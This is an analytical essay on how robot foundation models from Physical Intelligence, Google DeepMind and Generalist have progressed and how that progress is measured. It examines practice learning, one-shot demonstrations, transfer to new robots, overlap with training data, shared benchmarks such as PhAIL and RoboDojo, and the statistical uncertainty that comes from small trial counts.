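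In November 2025, Physical Intelligence turned to reliability and speed. Its π0.6 model had a larger backbone than π0.5 and was trained on more robot data. In *π∗0.6*, Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) adapted π0.6 to learn from its own attempts. They first fine-tuned the model on demonstrations of a task. The robot then attempted that task hundreds of times while people marked each attempt as a success or a failure. On some tasks, an operator also sometimes took over to correct mistakes.

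A second network, called a value function, learned to estimate how many steps remained until the task was done. Suppose it estimates 400 steps, and one second later, after 50 more steps, it estimates 330. The robot has made 70 steps' worth of progress in 50 steps, so those movements have an advantage of +20. If the estimate had fallen only to 380, the advantage would be −30. The training program labels movements as positive if their advantage is above a chosen threshold and negative otherwise, then trains the robot model on all of them with their labels. When the robot works on its own, the model is given the positive label so that it produces movements like those labeled positive in training.

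This practice more than doubled throughput and roughly halved the failure rate on making espresso and folding mixed laundry, compared with the same model trained on demonstrations alone. Most of the extra throughput must have come from speed, because cutting failures from 20% to 10%, for example, would produce only an eighth more finished tasks at the same speed. On box assembly, throughput fell after the first round of practice and doubled after the second, so a comparison after the first round would have suggested that the method didn't work.

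Amin and colleagues also ran π0.5 and π0.6 on these tasks as general pretrained models, whereas the finished π∗0.6 had specialized in each task. Its lead over them therefore comes from both a better starting model and hundreds of practice attempts. Language models such as ChatGPT also improved greatly through post-training, so this kind of progress is consistent with robotics following their path. But if Physical Intelligence has to collect several hundred more attempts for each new task, most of its robots' skill does not yet come from broad pretraining.

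Physical Intelligence did not measure any task in the same way for all three releases.

| Task | π0, October 2024 | π0.5, April 2025 | π∗0.6, November 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Folding T-shirts and shorts | Up to 4 points in about 5 minutes | No comparable test | Success or failure within 200 seconds |
| Assembling a cardboard box | Up to 5 points | No comparable test | Success or failure within 600 seconds, including stacking |
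| Tidying unfamiliar rooms | No comparable test | Share of steps completed | No comparable test |
| Making espresso | No comparable test | No comparable test | Success or failure within 200 seconds |

Laundry comes closest to a repeated test. Amin and colleagues describe their T-shirt test as the standard task from the π0 paper, but the scoring became stricter between 2024 and 2025. A robot that folded a shirt perfectly in four minutes would have earned full marks in 2024 but failed in 2025. One that folded it in time but left it in the wrong place would have scored three out of four in 2024 and zero in 2025. Comparing the published scores would therefore understate the improvement on this task. Generalist, which looked at both boxes when it compared folding speeds, reports that they differ too.

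### Gemini Robotics

Google's series began in March 2025 with *Gemini Robotics*, which introduced models built on Gemini 2.0, the company's general-purpose model at the time. Version 1.5 followed later that year. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics 1.5* compares this version with the original and with On-Device, a model that runs on the robot's own computer, using a progress score in which 1 is a perfect result.

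Version 1.5 outperformed both earlier models in all five kinds of test. It scored 0.83 in familiar conditions, 0.81 when the scene looked different, 0.76 with new instructions, 0.70 on new tasks and 0.54 when the robot had to generalize its movements. Using the same measure for all three models makes them easier to compare, and the separate scores show differences that an average would hide. The results fit the idea that much of the progress in robotics comes from general models, because version 1.5 did better with unfamiliar scenes and instructions than with unfamiliar movements.

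A progress score gives credit for partly completed tasks, so version 1.5's score of 0.83 doesn't mean that it completed 83% of its tasks. At the Robot Olympics, too, the share of steps completed was well above the share of attempts finished.

Gemini Robotics 2, released in July 2026, can control a humanoid's whole body. Earlier versions controlled only the upper body, for work at a table. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) describes a humanoid that walks to a table, picks up a watering can and places it on a low shelf. The model can also control a five-fingered hand with 22 degrees of freedom (independent ways to move) and work with other robots on a shared job.

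The published results for these new skills are uneven. *Gemini Robotics 2*, a blog post by the software vendor eesel AI about Google DeepMind's figures, gives a success rate of 89.6% for precise insertion with a two-fingered gripper. With the five-fingered hand, the robot sealed a ziplock bag in 40% of attempts and succeeded at a screwing task in 36%. Google DeepMind's product page, also titled *Gemini Robotics 2*, lists screwing in a light bulb as an example of the model's dexterity. This may be the same task that had the 36% success rate.

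Version 2's figures cannot be compared with version 1.5's because Google moved to harder tasks and a more complicated hand, and counted successes instead of partial progress. A chart going from 0.83 in 2025 to 36% in 2026 would wrongly suggest a collapse in performance. The difference between the results with the gripper and with the hand also shows how much a change of hardware can affect a score.

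The smaller models in the series allow a fairer comparison. Google DeepMind (2026) tested On-Device 1 and On-Device 2 on robots that neither model had encountered before post-training. On-Device 2 learned faster and ended with a significantly higher success rate. According to Parada, it typically needs fewer than 200 examples and a few hours to adapt to a new two-armed robot. Because both generations faced the same unfamiliar robots, the comparison is evidence of progress on the transfer test.

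### Shared tests and rates of growth

Language-model developers avoided many of these difficulties because their tests consisted of text. Anyone could give a newer model the SuperGLUE questions that BERT and GPT-3 had answered. The questions cost little to reuse and stay the same, whereas changes in lighting or a worn gripper can alter a robot test. Although some questions leaked into training data, the tests let researchers compare models from different years on the same measure.

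Google can make a similar comparison for the part of its system that works most like a language model, Gemini Robotics ER 2, which looks at a scene, plans the steps and directs the model that moves the robot. Google's *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* compares it on safety benchmarks with its predecessor, ER 1.6, and with other companies' models, and it did better than all of them. But a good score on following safety instructions doesn't show that the robot can do a physical task such as closing a ziplock bag.

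Comparing how well an old and a new model control movement requires running both on the same robot. Outsiders can do this with π0 because Physical Intelligence released the model's weights and code in February 2025. Generalist and Google DeepMind have offered GEN-1 and Gemini Robotics 2 only to early-access partners, which makes it much harder for outsiders to repeat the companies' comparisons.

In all three series, newer models do better than older ones on tasks their developers chose, but these comparisons are much weaker evidence of how fast performance is growing. A forecaster needs results on the same measure from at least three dates to tell steady growth from a single jump, and Generalist's success rates cover only two. Physical Intelligence compared π0 with π0.5 on tidying rooms, then π0.5 with π0.6 on laundry, coffee and boxes, so nobody can multiply the two gains to get the improvement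 from 2024 to the end of 2025. Google's comparisons have the same gap between versions 1.5 and 2.

How large a gain looks also depends on whether a company reports success rates or failure rates. Between GEN-0 and GEN-1, the average success rate rose by about half, while the failure rate fell by a factor of 36. The improvement would look much smaller on a chart of success rates, where GEN-1 is near the maximum of 100%, than on a chart of failure rates.

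Box-folding speed comes closest to a single measure of progress across three dates. Generalist reports that π0, released in October 2024, and GEN-0, released in November 2025, each took roughly 34 seconds to fold identical boxes, while GEN-1 took about 12 seconds in April 2026. The timings come from two companies' robots, and Generalist, which made the fastest robot, chose which timings to compare. Taken at face value, they show that speed did not improve for a year and then nearly tripled in five months.

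## Learning a new task from one demonstration or an instruction

GEN-1 achieved near-perfect results on boxes and phones after engineers trained it on each of those tasks. Robots can keep getting faster and more reliable this way while every new job still requires another round of recording and training. GPT-3 could learn a language task from a few examples in its input, whereas strong results had typically required thousands to hundreds of thousands of labeled examples per task, according to Brown and colleagues. Comparing a robot model with GPT-3 in particular, rather than with language models in general, relies on this ability more than on any other.

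Learning a task from one demonstration or an instruction matters even more for robots than for language models, because somebody has to record each robot example. The owner of a household robot could teach it new chores if each took only a short demonstration or a typed sentence. If each took an hour of teleoperation, a thousand chores would take a thousand hours, and the owner would have to hire an operator to add another.

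### What one example did for GPT-3

Generalist AI reports that GPT-3 averaged roughly 45% with one example and 65% with around a hundred across a broad suite of tasks. These figures closely match GPT-3's results on a single made-up task, in which it had to recover a word after a program inserted a random punctuation mark or space between the letters. It succeeded 45.4% of the time with one example and 67.2% with 100. Brown and colleagues also charted an average over 42 benchmarks but warned against treating it as a rigorous measure.

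The suite covered more than two dozen existing datasets, including ones for translation, trivia and reading comprehension. The researchers also invented tasks that were unlikely to be in GPT-3's training data. In one, they defined the made-up verb "screeg" as swinging a sword at something, and GPT-3 wrote a plausible sentence with it.

| Task | No examples | One example | Many examples |
|---|---|---|---|
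| Trivia questions | 64.3% | 68.0% | 71.2% |
| Word analogies from a college entrance exam | 53.7% | 59.1% | 65.2% |
| Removing inserted symbols from a word | 8.3% | 45.4% | 67.2% |
| Restoring a word with rotated letters | 3.7% | 21.7% | 37.9% |
| Restoring a word spelled backward | 0.1% | 0.5% | 0.4% |

Examples helped GPT-3 only a little with trivia, because a question about one author doesn't reveal the name of another, and the model could only give answers it had learned in training. It could almost never remove symbols inserted into a word until it had an example, which Brown and colleagues took as a sign that it was learning the task on the spot. Even many examples didn't help it restore words spelled backward. To measure how much one example helps, we therefore need to compare the score with one example to the score with none.

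### How GEN-1.5 uses a demonstration

Suppose someone wants a robot to twist the lid off a jar. A person opens a jar once with a pair of handheld grippers, which takes 3 to 12 seconds, while the equipment records the camera images and the grippers' movements. An operator then drags this recording into GEN-1.5's 30-second context, and the robot's own latest observations fill the remaining 18 to 27 seconds. With its weights unchanged, the model predicts the next movements as it always does, and the robot opens the jar in front of it.

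The model usually gets more information than a person would get from watching, because the recording contains the movements as well as the images. Generalist AI reports that a demonstration with bare hands, seen through the robot's cameras, sometimes works too. So can a demonstration from a simulator, although GEN-1.5's pretraining included no simulated data. An operator can also combine two recordings, such as one of unzipping a pouch and one of taking money out of it. The robot then does both in turn, adding movements between them that neither recording contains. Generalist shows these abilities in videos but gives no success rates.

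Harvey (2026), in *Watch Once, Learn Fast*, points out that once the demonstration leaves the context, the model retains nothing from it, so the operator has to supply it again the next time. GPT-3 had the same limitation, but it is more awkward for a robot because the demonstration takes up context that could otherwise hold a longer memory of what the robot has just done.

### Results on ten tasks

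With one demonstration, GEN-1.5 succeeded in an average of 59% of attempts across ten tasks, including handling zippers, opening jars and taking money out of wallets. After ten gradient steps on five minutes of data per task, or about 50 demonstrations, the average rose to 83%. In a test on one task, it succeeded in 66.5% of attempts after a single gradient step on one minute of data.

Generalist AI describes the tasks as simple and short, and the success rates as modest. It says skills learned in context are more brittle than those of fine-tuned models, although the robot can handle some disturbances and recover from some mistakes.

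The company doesn't publish the number of attempts or the result for each task. It gives a standard deviation of 10 percentage points for the 59% but doesn't explain what varied. The figure could be the spread between tasks, which would suggest two dozen attempts or more at each of the ten tasks. With only ten attempts per task, chance alone would typically produce a spread of about 16 points, even if the tasks were equally hard. The figure could instead be the uncertainty in the overall average, in which case there were only about two dozen attempts in total. The first reading fits the term "standard deviation" better, but it implies far more evidence than the second.

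A more serious omission is the success rate without a demonstration. There are few sensible things to do with a closed jar, and a model pretrained on recordings from thousands of homes and workplaces might twist the lid without any prompting. If it never did, the demonstration would account for the whole 59%, but if it did so half the time, the demonstration would have added only nine points, a small gain much like that from an example in GPT-3's trivia test.

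Another useful control would be to demonstrate the wrong task, to check whether the robot follows the demonstration or just reacts to the scene. The tester could also replay the recorded movements without a model. Engineers have taught robots by guiding them through movements since the 1950s, and replay can succeed if the objects stay where they were. Generalist says that GEN-1.5 copes with new object positions and sizes, which replay could not do reliably, but a success rate for replay on the same ten tasks would show how much of the 59% depends on that ability.

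### Where the parallel with GPT-3 breaks down

The 83% came after ten gradient steps on 50 demonstrations, which is fine-tuning. It isn't comparable to GPT-3's few-shot results, because Brown and colleagues deliberately left fine-tuning out of their tests and kept the model's weights fixed.

Earlier robot models could need tens of thousands of gradient steps to learn a new task, according to Generalist AI, whereas GEN-1.5 was fine-tuned for only ten, which changed its weights by less than 0.15%. It also used five minutes of data, compared with the hour GEN-1 needed, though GEN-1 reached much higher success rates on longer tasks. This is progress on the new-task test, but it comes from making an older method, fine-tuning, work with less data and training. The counterpart of GPT-3's few-shot score would be GEN-1.5's success rate with several demonstrations of one task in its context, and a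 30-second context has room for only a handful.

| | GPT-3 | GEN-1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | More than two dozen datasets, plus invented tasks | Ten short manipulation tasks |
| Size of each test | 2,000 problems per arithmetic test; 10,000 words per word puzzle | Not reported |
| Success with no example | Reported | Not reported |
| Examples in the input | None, one, or typically 10 to 100 | One |
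| Smaller models on the same tasks | Seven | Not reported |
| Search for test tasks in the training data | Automated, for each benchmark | Described for one case of unusual tool use |

The percentages also can't be compared directly. Random guessing scores about 33% on ANLI's three-way questions, while a robot moving at random would not open any jars. GPT-3's 45% on inserted symbols and GEN-1.5's 59% on jars and zippers therefore do not show that the robot model learns better. Generalist's average also depends on the difficulty of the tasks it chose.

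Generalist says that one-shot learning emerged from large-scale pretraining and that it did not train GEN-1.5 to do this. Results from smaller models are missing, and they matter because GPT-3's gains from examples usually grew with model size. Showing that scale caused the one-shot learning would require evidence that a smaller model, or an earlier version of the same one, failed on these tasks.

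Generalist suggests that the ability may have come from repetition in the training data, which is plausible. People who pack boxes or sort parts repeat the same action every few seconds, so a 30-second stretch of their work may contain several repetitions. A model learns to predict the next one by continuing the pattern, and it could use a demonstration in the same way. But inserting a demonstration also creates an abrupt jump from one time and place to another, and GEN-1.5's pretraining data had no such jumps, so repetition can't be the whole explanation.

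### One model in place of tuned specialists

Giving a robot an instruction takes even less effort than demonstrating the task. The strongest example is Physical Intelligence's π0.7, released in April 2026. It has about 5 billion parameters and is built on Google's Gemma 3, an open model that takes in text and images. In *π0.7*, Ai, Amin and colleagues report training it to use much more detailed prompts than the company's earlier models used.

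A prompt for peeling vegetables might name the task, the immediate step ("pick up the peeler"), the desired speed, and a quality score from 1 to 5. It can also include images, generated by a separate model, of how the scene should look a few seconds later. During training, the quality score and other labels describe how well each recording went, so the model can learn even from clumsy and failed attempts. At run time, the operator always requests a quality of 5 and no mistakes, so that the model doesn't imitate those attempts.

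The labels make more data usable. The researchers trained eight models on the best 30%, 50%, 80% or all of a set of laundry recordings, with and without the labels. The models trained with labels kept improving as the researchers added lower-quality recordings, while those trained without them could get worse.

The same π0.7 model made espresso, folded laundry and built boxes without further training on any of these tasks. Its success rates were close to those of the specialist π∗0.6 models, each trained through practice on one task. It also finished more boxes and more of the hardest laundry per hour than they did. On six other tasks, such as slicing a zucchini and replacing a trash bag, it performed nearly as well as versions of π0.6 tuned on demonstrations of each task.

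This is a good result on the specialist test, but it relied partly on the specialists, because π0.7's training data included recordings of π∗0.6 practicing the same tasks. When Ai and colleagues trained a version without recordings of earlier models, it did significantly worse on all four tasks they compared. Physical Intelligence can therefore combine many skills in one model, which is useful because it would otherwise have to maintain dozens, but for these tasks someone had to build a specialist first. The comparison also doesn't test performance on new tasks, because all of these tasks were in the training data.

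### Shirts on an unfamiliar robot

Ai and colleagues next tested whether π0.7 could fold a T-shirt with a pair of UR5e industrial arms. Physical Intelligence had recorded plenty of folding on a light, two-armed robot, but none on its UR5e arms, which are longer and heavier and have a different reach.

It succeeded in 80% of attempts. For comparison, ten of the company's most experienced operators teleoperated the same arms, making three attempts each without practice. They averaged 375 hours' experience and had folded shirts on the lighter robot, but never on this one. Ai and colleagues report that the operators succeeded 80.6% of the time, though that figure isn't possible with 30 attempts (24 successes would be 80.0%). The operators scored slightly higher on partial progress, 90.9% against 85.6%.

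In the examples from the lighter machine, operators often tilted the gripper to pin the cloth against the table before lifting it. On the UR5e, π0.7 instead grasped the cloth from straight above, which suits the bigger arm better. Generated images of the next stage of the fold also raised its score, perhaps because they showed what a good grasp would look like on the new robot.

This is some of the clearest evidence so far for transfer to a new embodiment, but it doesn't show that π0.7 folds as well as an expert. The shirt began flat on the table, which is easier than taking it from a basket. The researchers do not report how many attempts the robot made, and the 30 human attempts are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 63% to 90%. The operators would presumably have improved after an hour with the unfamiliar arms. Their result measures how hard it is for a skilled person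 to switch robots on the first few tries, and π0.7 handled the switch about equally well.

### The air fryer

On tasks that were new to every robot, π0.7's results depended on the length of the task. Given only an instruction, it could press the plunger of a French press, scoop rice into a cooker, wipe a pair of headphones and spin a desk fan, although Physical Intelligence had not collected data for any of them. Ai and colleagues put the success rate at 60% to 80% on unfamiliar tasks, or familiar tasks on unfamiliar robots, compared with over 90% on many familiar tasks. If these rates hold up on tasks that outsiders choose, they would be a strong result on the new-task test, because nobody had to demonstrate the new tasks.

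Longer tasks did not work this way. The robot failed when it was simply asked to cook a sweet potato in an air fryer. π0.7 could do the task when a person coached it one instruction at a time: open the air fryer, pick up the sweet potato, put it in, close the air fryer. Physical Intelligence's older models did very poorly with the same kind of help, so the success depended on π0.7's ability to follow instructions as well as on the coaching.

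Ai and colleagues then used the coaching sessions to train a second model to give the instructions. With this model, the robot loaded the air fryer about as well as it had with a person coaching it. The person had supplied only the plan, so the robot learned a new job without teleoperation. Coaching still takes a person's time for each long task, and it can work only if the robot can already carry out each step.

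### Whether the task was new

π0.7 may have needed less new skill than the air-fryer example suggests. The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included* reported that the company had found only two training episodes in which a robot closed an air fryer, along with some recordings from the public DROID dataset. In one DROID clip, a robot arm opens an air fryer's drawer and puts a bottle inside. Apart from the object and the robot, that is nearly the same task.

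Physical Intelligence called the recordings "quite different" from what its own robot did. Ai and colleagues also concede that nobody can be certain which tasks are new to a model trained on so much data, since a related skill may appear under another label or in the background of another task. They argue that "remixing" familiar skills is the essence of compositional generalization, the ability to combine known parts in new ways, and that users benefit equally whether or not the result is truly new.

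Their general argument is reasonable, but the air fryer is a weak example of it. Composition means joining parts that did not occur together in training. In the DROID clip, the robot already opens the drawer and puts something in it, and the other two episodes show the drawer being closed. π0.7 demonstrably added a new object and a different robot, which is transfer, much as with the T-shirt.

Another experiment in the same paper supports Physical Intelligence's case better. In the robot's training recordings, people cleared tables by putting trash in the trash can and dishes in a bin. In the test, researchers told the robot to put the dishes in the trash can and the trash in the bin. A model that repeated its closest recording would have put everything in the wrong place. π0.7 did much better than the older models, so it could combine a familiar object with a destination that contradicted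 its training. This is real recombination, though a simple kind, because the robot already knew how to pick up a plate and drop something in a can.

The distinction also matters to users. A model that recombines ten known steps can do many jobs, while one that needs a close match for each job can do only those that somebody has recorded. With a large enough dataset, the owner of an ordinary kitchen might not notice a difference between the two until they buy an appliance that works in an unusual way.

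GEN-1.5's pretraining data may also have included its ten test tasks. Generalist AI says only that it did not deliberately include them, and recordings from thousands of homes very likely include jars and zippers. The company describes this sort of adaptation as closer to "reminding the model of something it nearly knows".

Generalist's most surprising example came after fine-tuning on five minutes of demonstrations, rather than from a single demonstration. The demonstrations showed a block being swept into a bowl with a brush. When the robot was given a dustpan instead, it scooped up the block and tipped it into the bowl. Generalist searched descriptions of almost 1.9 million pretraining scenes and found nothing very similar. This check is useful, but it can miss actions that the descriptions left out.

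### How a held-out test could decide

Brown and colleagues could check for overlap more directly because their data was text. They searched the training data for their 2,000 three-digit addition problems and found only 17. GPT-3's wrong answers often came from failing to carry a 1, which suggests it was calculating rather than recalling answers. The researchers also removed from each benchmark every question that shared a long run of words with the training text, then compared the score on the remaining questions with the original score. Robot developers can't use the same method because two recordings of a robot opening a drawer never match exactly.

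Researchers can instead remove recordings before training and see which abilities disappear. Ai and colleagues ran a version of this experiment by training one π0.7 model without the 20% of robot data that had the most varied tasks and another without a random 20%. The first did substantially worse on unfamiliar short tasks. This shows that variety helped, but it can't settle the dispute, because the varied recordings may have included both the separate parts of the test tasks and close matches for the whole tasks.

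A more precise experiment would remove the close matches and keep the parts. For the air fryer, the two explanations make different predictions.

| What the tester changes | If the model needs a close match | If the model recombines parts |
|---|---|---|
| Removes all recordings of air fryers | Success falls sharply | Success falls slightly |
| Also removes recordings of objects going into drawers, but keeps drawers opening and objects going into other containers | The robot fails | The robot often succeeds |
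| Removes every recording of a drawer opening | The robot fails | The robot fails |
| Keeps all the data, but tests a newly invented device that needs familiar movements in an unfamiliar order | The robot fails | The robot often succeeds |

The tester would need to compare each reduced dataset with one that had lost the same amount of data at random, as in the π0.7 experiment. They would also need about 40 attempts with each model to distinguish a 70% success rate from a 40% one with reasonable confidence.

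The invented device in the last row avoids the expense of retraining a large model several times, just as "screeg" did for language. It might be a box whose panel has to slide left before a lever will lift. An outside tester could build it cheaply and test GEN-1.5 on it with no demonstration, the right demonstration and the wrong one, or test π0.7 with and without coaching. A second device could require a movement that is rare in any dataset, such as tracing a spiral groove. If a robot could do that after one demonstration but not before, it would have learned the movement rather than just recombined old ones. The tester would have to keep both designs secret until the developer had finished training, and build new devices once recordings of the first pair had spread.

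## Independent tests on shared robots

Almost every success rate so far comes from the company that built the model, testing it on its own robots. Until recently, robotics had few shared tests comparable to SuperGLUE. Those that now exist mostly cover older, openly released models, and the measured differences between models are often too small to be sure of.

### Why common tests came late

Every laboratory has its own arms, grippers, cameras and lighting, and even the floor can matter. Understanding Robots' *Why testing robot models is even harder than testing LLMs* describes a Fauna Robotics robot that could walk on almost any surface except one high-friction carpet, which led the company to buy many carpets.

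Trials are slow as well. A program can send 250 questions to a language model in parallel, but after most robot trials a person has to put the objects back, and the robot may overheat or break. The start-up Pantograph took a day and a half to run 160 trials of GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 on six robots, or about 18 per robot per day. As a result, most benchmarks have few tasks; the independent evaluator Robocurve uses six.

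Nobody can crumple a towel the same way twice, so two models never start from exactly the same scene. A simulator can repeat a scene perfectly, but it has the problems with friction and contact that Goldberg described.

### How PhAIL times a robot

PhAIL, the Physical AI Leaderboard, avoids some of these problems by running every model on the same hardware. Positronic Robotics, which makes software for training and running robot models, launched it in spring 2026. The paper *PhAIL* (Arkhangelskiy, 2026) describes the method and the results for four models.

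The robot is a single Franka arm with a two-fingered gripper and two cameras, one on its wrist. It has to move wooden spoons, towels, scissors and batteries from one bin to another, as a warehouse picker does. None of the four models could do this without further training, so Positronic trained each on the same 449 demonstrations, about 13 hours of work, using the default recipe from the model's code.

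A scheduler then picks a model at random for each run. The operator doesn't know which model is in control and may intervene only to stop the robot for safety. Each run contains several items and has a total time limit of 30 seconds per item, so a robot that gets stuck on one battery can spend more than 30 seconds on it.

Most robot papers would report the share of items moved. Positronic's *How do you know if you're making progress?* points out that this can give the same score to a robot that slowly picks five items without a mistake and one that quickly picks five and fumbles two. PhAIL instead records T, the time from one successful placement to the next, and estimates the whole distribution:

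F(t) = P(T ≤ t)

If F(30) is 0.5, the robot places half of its items within 30 seconds. The robot can never place a battery that rolls out of reach, so that battery counts as T = ∞, and the curve levels off below 1. If an item is still in the bin when time runs out, the robot might have moved it eventually, so the calculation treats its time only as longer than the time already spent on it.

Human-relative throughput reduces the curve to one number. For each kind of object, Arkhangelskiy calculates the average time per item, counting no item as more than 240 seconds:

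average time = ∫₀²⁴⁰ (1 − F(t)) dt

human-relative throughput = human average time / model average time

The human average comes from 396 runs in which a person teleoperated the same arm. If the person takes 10 seconds and the model takes 80, the model scores 12.5%. The published score is the mean of these percentages for the four kinds of object.

A program estimates how much each score could vary by chance by resampling the runs at random 1,000 times, with repeats allowed, and recalculating the score each time. The middle 95% of the results form the confidence interval. The program resamples whole runs rather than single items because items in one run share the same lighting and starting positions.

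| | Average time per item, in seconds | Human-relative throughput | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person teleoperating the arm | 10.5 | 100% | |
| π0.5, Physical Intelligence | 77.7 | 13.8% | 12.2% to 15.7% |
| GR00T N1.6, Nvidia | 77.2 | 13.3% | 12.0% to 15.2% |
| ACT | 100.9 | 10.5% | 9.2% to 13.2% |
| SmolVLA, Hugging Face | 165.8 | 6.4% | 5.7% to 7.5% |

The best models were about seven times slower than a person using the same arm, and none reached 19% on any of the four objects. Slowness was a bigger problem than dropped items. Depending on the model, 64% to 89% of runs ended because time ran out, while the robots lost 4% to 6% of items outside the work area. The research group Epoch AI estimates that robots are generally 3 to 10 times slower than people, but it doesn't consider speed the main obstacle to deployment because a robot can work 20 hours a day.

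PhAIL also provides an independent version of the specialist test, although that wasn't its purpose. ACT is a small model with no earlier training on robot data, so it learned to move an arm entirely from the 13 hours of demonstrations. π0.5 and GR00T had broad robot pretraining and were roughly a quarter faster. That supports pretraining, but the gain is modest for thousands of hours of recordings. SmolVLA was also pretrained and did much worse than ACT.

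The training recipe may have hurt π0.5's performance. PhAIL used a recipe that trains only small sets of added weights and freezes the rest, and a similar recipe worked badly for π0.5 in Cowling's experiments. Arkhangelskiy acknowledges that better recipes could change the rankings.

A small change to the table setup could also affect the results. Positronic varied which side the outside camera and the destination bin were on. When they were on opposite sides, the nearer bin partly blocked the camera's view of the farther one, and GR00T's completion rate dropped from 57.8% to 35.6%, while π0.5 lost only six points. If the two models had been tested in different layouts, either could have looked clearly better, depending on which layout each was given.

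### How many attempts it takes

Arkhangelskiy looked at 13 robot papers published from 2023 to 2025, including those on RT-2, π0, π0.5 and π∗0.6. The experiments typically used 10 to 20 attempts per condition, and none of the papers gave confidence intervals.

Suppose a company's old model succeeds in 15 of 25 attempts and its new one in 20 of 25. The Wilson interval, a standard method for success rates, gives the range of true rates that fit such a result:

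(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed rate, n is the number of attempts and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. For the old model, p is 0.6 and n is 25. The middle of the interval is 0.587 and it extends 0.179 either way, so the true rate could be anywhere from 41% to 77%. For the new model, p is 0.8 and the range is 61% to 91%. Combining the two ranges shows that, despite the observed rise from 60% to 80%, the new model could be anywhere from 5 points worse than the old one to 42 points better.

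More attempts narrow the interval slowly, because halving it takes about four times as many. In an example from NVIDIA's *How to Evaluate General-Purpose Robot Policies for Real-World Deployment*, a robot that succeeds in 90% of 70 attempts could have a true success rate from 80.5% to 95.9%. After 1,030 attempts, the range is still 88.0% to 91.8%. At Pantograph's pace, one robot would need almost two months to make 1,030 attempts.

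Detecting a very large improvement, such as the one Generalist reported for vacuum servicing, takes far fewer attempts. Two good models that perform similarly are harder to tell apart, and this is the usual situation on a leaderboard.

Arkhangelskiy compares whole curves, which show the share of objects placed over time. For each kind of object, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test measures the largest gap between the two models' curves, and PhAIL averages these gaps over the four objects. If one model has placed 60% of its spoons after 40 seconds and another 45%, the gap at that time is 15 percentage points. This test usually separated GR00T from ACT with 25 runs per object and π0.5 from ACT with 30, while success rates at 30 or 60 seconds usually could not. Each run contains about four placements, so 25 runs give about 100 placements per object and 30 give about 120.

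The paper says the curve test needs about 30 times fewer runs than a test based on success rates, which would take 600 to 1,500 for each object. That comparison favors the curve test because the 600 to 1,500 runs are for detecting a five-point difference, whereas the curves of the three closest pairs were 12 to 18 points apart on average at their widest. By the formula Arkhangelskiy gives, about 85 paired attempts would be enough to detect a 15-point difference in success rates, even if the two models often disagreed. The curve test probably does need fewer runs, but closer to three times fewer than 30 when the differences are of similar size.

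Neither method showed a clear difference in performance between π0.5 and GR00T. Each of the top three models also came first on a different measure. GR00T placed the most items within 30 seconds (51%, against 47% for π0.5 and 44% for ACT). π0.5 had the highest human-relative throughput. ACT was the most likely to place an item faster than the person, with about a 13% chance, because it was often quick when it didn't get stuck.

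### Faster than a person, and less reliable

By late November 2026, GPT-6 Astra and other newer models had joined the leaderboard. A report from that month listed reliability and successes per minute for several of them. The last two columns are calculated on the assumption that reliability has its usual meaning, the share of attempts that succeed, so dividing successes per minute by reliability gives attempts per minute.

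| | Reliability | Successes per minute | Attempts per minute | Failures per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person teleoperating the arm | 94.7% | 1.83 | 1.9 | 6 |
| FLUX-mimic-x | 71.2% | 3.08 | 4.3 | 75 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 64.1% | 0.45 | 0.7 | 15 |
| π0.5 | 55.6% | 1.58 | 2.8 | 76 |

FLUX-mimic-x failed at over a quarter of its attempts, or 75 an hour, but it moved more items than the person because it made more than twice as many attempts. The extra speed is worth the failures if a failed grasp leaves the item in the bin, where the robot can try again, but not if a worker has to pick something up from the floor more than once a minute.

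The person in the table is also hampered by teleoperating the arm, which means gripping with two metal fingers and feeling the object much less than by hand. Arkhangelskiy's May paper mentions a human pace of about 2.7 seconds per item, apparently by hand, against 10.5 seconds by teleoperation. A robot that beats the teleoperator may still be several times slower than a warehouse worker.

GPT-6 Astra's result is the most surprising in the table, because OpenAI built it as a general model, not a robot controller. It was more reliable than π0.5, but with a hundred attempts each, the 8.5-point gap could be chance. It was also very slow, taking about 85 seconds per attempt. Understanding Robots had already observed in September that the model pauses for seconds between movements and is far too large to run on board a robot.

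Some of that slowness came from the software around the model. Laurente-Ticong's *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark* describes a test in which Robocurve had Astra use robot arms to stand three bottles upright. With the original controls, Astra succeeded in 5 of 10 attempts and typically took 16.6 minutes. Robocurve then added tools that let Astra adjust its speed and send several commands at once. Astra succeeded in all 10 attempts, typically in 4 minutes, and the average computing cost per attempt fell from $164.34 to $12.72. The model had not changed, so a language model's leaderboard result partly measures the controls written for it.

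The May and November results can't be read as a trend. The teleoperator averaged 10.5 seconds per item in May, or nearly six items a minute, but fewer than two a minute in November, so the tasks, the operators or the way of counting must have changed. For the same reason, π0.5's rise from about 14% of the human rate to 86% doesn't show how much the model improved. Even figures from the same spring can be hard to compare. Positronic's *Nebius Build Berlin* (2026), a presentation from April, put the best model at 5% of human throughput, a month before the paper's 13.8%. Positronic lists separate baselines for people and for teleoperated robots, which may explain most of the difference.

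### Averages over many tasks

*RoboDojo* (2026) covers much more than bin picking, with 42 tasks in simulation and 18 on physical robots, six for each of three kinds of robot. Academics from the University of Hong Kong, UC Berkeley, Tsinghua and other universities built it. They standardized how scenes are reset and let outside teams run their models on the physical robots remotely.

The simulated tasks fall into five groups: generalization, precision, long tasks, memory and open tasks. In one task, the robot must insert tubes into a rack. In another, it must arrange number tiles to form the largest possible number, which needs arithmetic more than dexterity. According to Understanding Robots, GPT-6 Astra excelled at tasks like the number tiles and struggled with precise ones, while the best specialized robot models did the opposite. Astra briefly had the highest average because enough of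 the 42 tasks tested general knowledge.

The choice of tasks can decide such a ranking. Suppose one model completes 90% of the tasks that require knowledge and 20% of those that require precision, while another completes 40% and 60%. With equal numbers of each kind, the first model leads by 55% to 50%. If six tasks in ten require precision, the second leads by 52% to 48%. RoboDojo's organizers have since ranked systems such as Astra separately from models built to control robots. This avoids the odd comparison between the two groups but doesn't settle how much each skill should count.

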